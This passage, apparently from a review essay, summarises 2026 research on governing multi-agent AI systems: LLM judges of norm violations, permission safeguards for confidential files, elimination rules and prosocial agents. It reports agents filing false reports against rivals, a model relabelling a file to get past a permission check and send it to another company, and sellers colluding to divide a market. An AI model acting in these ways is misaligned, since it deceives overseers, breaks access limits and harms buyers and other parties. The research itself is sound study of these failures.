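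Newer models may do better, but the test was easy. The stories described everyday manners in about a hundred words, and nobody in them had a reason to hide a violation from the model. A model that recognises a norm may still break it, as did the sellers who read the ban on market division.

Judging whether agents have broken norms is harder when the agents compete. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulates social media marketing, rival chatbot services and a shared fishery, with GPT-5 Mini as the judge. Its verdicts matched those of a more expensive model for 81% to 89% of agents, and it was more likely to miss a violation than to report a false one.

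The agents could also report one another, and the system removed any agent that was reported. Half the agents were prone to breaking norms, and some of these filed false reports against their rivals. In two of the three settings, the system removed law-abiding agents nearly as fast as offenders. It worked better when it kept a record of each agent's reliability and penalised repeated false reports more and more heavily. The best version removed law-abiding agents half as often while catching the same share of offenders.

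The sellers' Oracle avoided this problem by reading the output figures directly, but a host that has to rely on reports also needs norms for the reporters.

### A written rule that worked

In some settings, a well-written rule is enough. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave language models the job of passing on a confidential file belonging to a company called Alpha. Sending it to a specialist at another company, Beta, earned the highest reward, 10 points. But the file could go to Beta only with approval, which reduced the reward to 9, or after an authorised clean-up of its contents. Keeping the work inside Alpha earned between 10 and 2 points, depending on how much pressure the experiment applied.

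The main study used four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

| Safeguard | Violations in 384 trials | Work completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 86.5% |
| Brief written rule | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Program that checks the file's current permission | 22 | 93.2% |
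| Program that checks the file's original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

The weaker program failed because some ordinary changes to the file, such as relabelling it, also changed its current permission, so a model could relabel it and then send it to Beta. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the 22 violations. The stronger program ignored such changes. It blocked forbidden attempts in 51 trials, and in 44 of these the model then finished the work legitimately.

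The detailed rule did as well as the stronger program and much better than the sellers' written ban. It stated that summarising, translating or relabelling a file did not lift the restriction, and it included instructions for what to do instead. A model could comply in a single decision and lose only one point in ten by asking for approval. The sellers' ban concerned a pattern that develops over many rounds and depends on both firms. Obeying it would cost a firm about a fifth of what it could earn by fully dividing the market. These differences may explain the results, but neither experiment varied them separately.

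Abdullah X argues that safety in multi-agent systems is partly a problem of institutional design, which includes the wording of the rule, the record of who has authority over what, the actions that software blocks, and the options left to an agent after a block. Two institutions with no violations can therefore be safe for different reasons. The detailed rule worked because the models never tried to break it, whereas the stronger program worked even when they did. A host that expects unfamiliar or hostile agents has reason to prefer the program.

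The evidence is narrower than the title suggests. One model made all the decisions in each of these trials, so we can learn little from them about how agents influence one another. Zero violations in 384 trials is also compatible with a true violation rate of nearly 1%.

### The case for designing institutions

In a companion paper, Pierucci and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on prompts and training alone. A model may learn goals that differ from its developer's, it may treat its principles as optional when they conflict with its goals, and agents that behave well separately may still collude when together. They therefore want designers to change the agents' incentives. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) similarly proposes research on audits, reputation systems and contracts that would lead agents to act for the people they represent.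 *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), on which Pierucci and colleagues build, proposes markets with taxes on harm to others, permanent records of activity and identities linked to legal owners.

The best evidence that rules make a difference comes from *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026), which changed one rule while keeping the agents and the task the same. Three agents with different resources had to contribute enough between them to reach a target. If they fell short, the rule determined who was eliminated: the poorest agent, the richest, one chosen at random, one chosen by vote, or nobody until the final round, when all three were eliminated. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are newer than the models in the Cournot experiment.

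Switching from the worst rule to the best reduced the share of eliminated agents by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. But the best rule differed between models. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for four of the others. A governance graph that restrains today's sellers would therefore need retesting whenever the models changed.

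Chen also found that wording can matter as much as incentives. GPT-5.1 agents eliminated the agent who would bear the loss in 81% of games when the rule specified which agent that was, but in only 22% when it did not, although the payoffs were identical. A designer who calculated only fines and profits, as in the deterrence condition, would have predicted no difference.

### The case for prosocial agents

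Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, accept that agents need good rules but argue that even the best rules are not enough. In their example, two firms use agents to develop software together. A contract can stop an agent from contributing nothing, but it cannot require hard work if nobody can observe effort. Selfish agents will then do as little as the contract allows, and both firms will be worse off than if both agents had worked hard.

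A contract can distinguish only between situations that it describes and that somebody can verify. If it cannot distinguish two situations that call for different actions, any single rule will be wrong in one of them. Huang and colleagues prove that some welfare is then lost under every mechanism they consider. However, they assume that under each of these mechanisms selfish agents will not choose the best joint action in some situations, which is already close to the conclusion. They acknowledge that the result would not hold if a contract could cover everything or offer unlimited payments for the right outcome. In the abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* for the machine-learning conference ICML, they claim only that no "common" mechanism can remove the loss, where the earlier preprint had "realistic".

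Their solution is to build agents that care about others. Such an agent maximises:

*V* = *u* + λ*W*

Here *u* is the agent's own payoff, *W* is the total payoff of all the agents, and λ is the weight the agent gives to that total. A selfish agent has a λ of zero. Huang and colleagues report that, with every type of contract and every model they tested, language-model agents with prosocial instructions preserved a shared resource better and earned more together than selfish ones.

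Unlike the value-based reasoning that Bench-Capon and Modgil propose, this doesn't require the agent to argue about which value comes first, but it still depends on what is inside the agent. Huang and colleagues concede that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless agents can verify each other's cooperativeness. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently choose the selfish option in one-off dilemmas. It adds that prosocial prompts or training can help if companies and users choose them, which the host of an open system cannot ensure. *CoopEval* therefore compares mechanisms that would make cooperation rational for agents that don't care about each other.

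Making the sellers prosocial could also make their behaviour worse. In the formula, *W* includes only the agents in the game, and the buyers in a Cournot market are not agents. If the two sellers in the first example each had a λ of 1, they would make about 34 units each instead of 40, and the price would rise from 60 to about 66. As λ increased further, they would approach the cartel's output of 30 each. To protect buyers, a designer would have to include their welfare in *W*, which requires knowing who they are and how prices affect them.

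Good intentions can also fail when agents misjudge what would help. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and each requested a share for its own task. When GPT-4.1 Mini agents pursued their own interests, efficiency was 0.997. When the prompt told them to maximise everyone's welfare, some asked for far more than their task needed, and efficiency fell to 0.825. Abdullah X noticed this only after the planned analysis, so it needs a separate test. With the same instruction and a cap of 30 units per request that the agents could not see, efficiency was 0.958.
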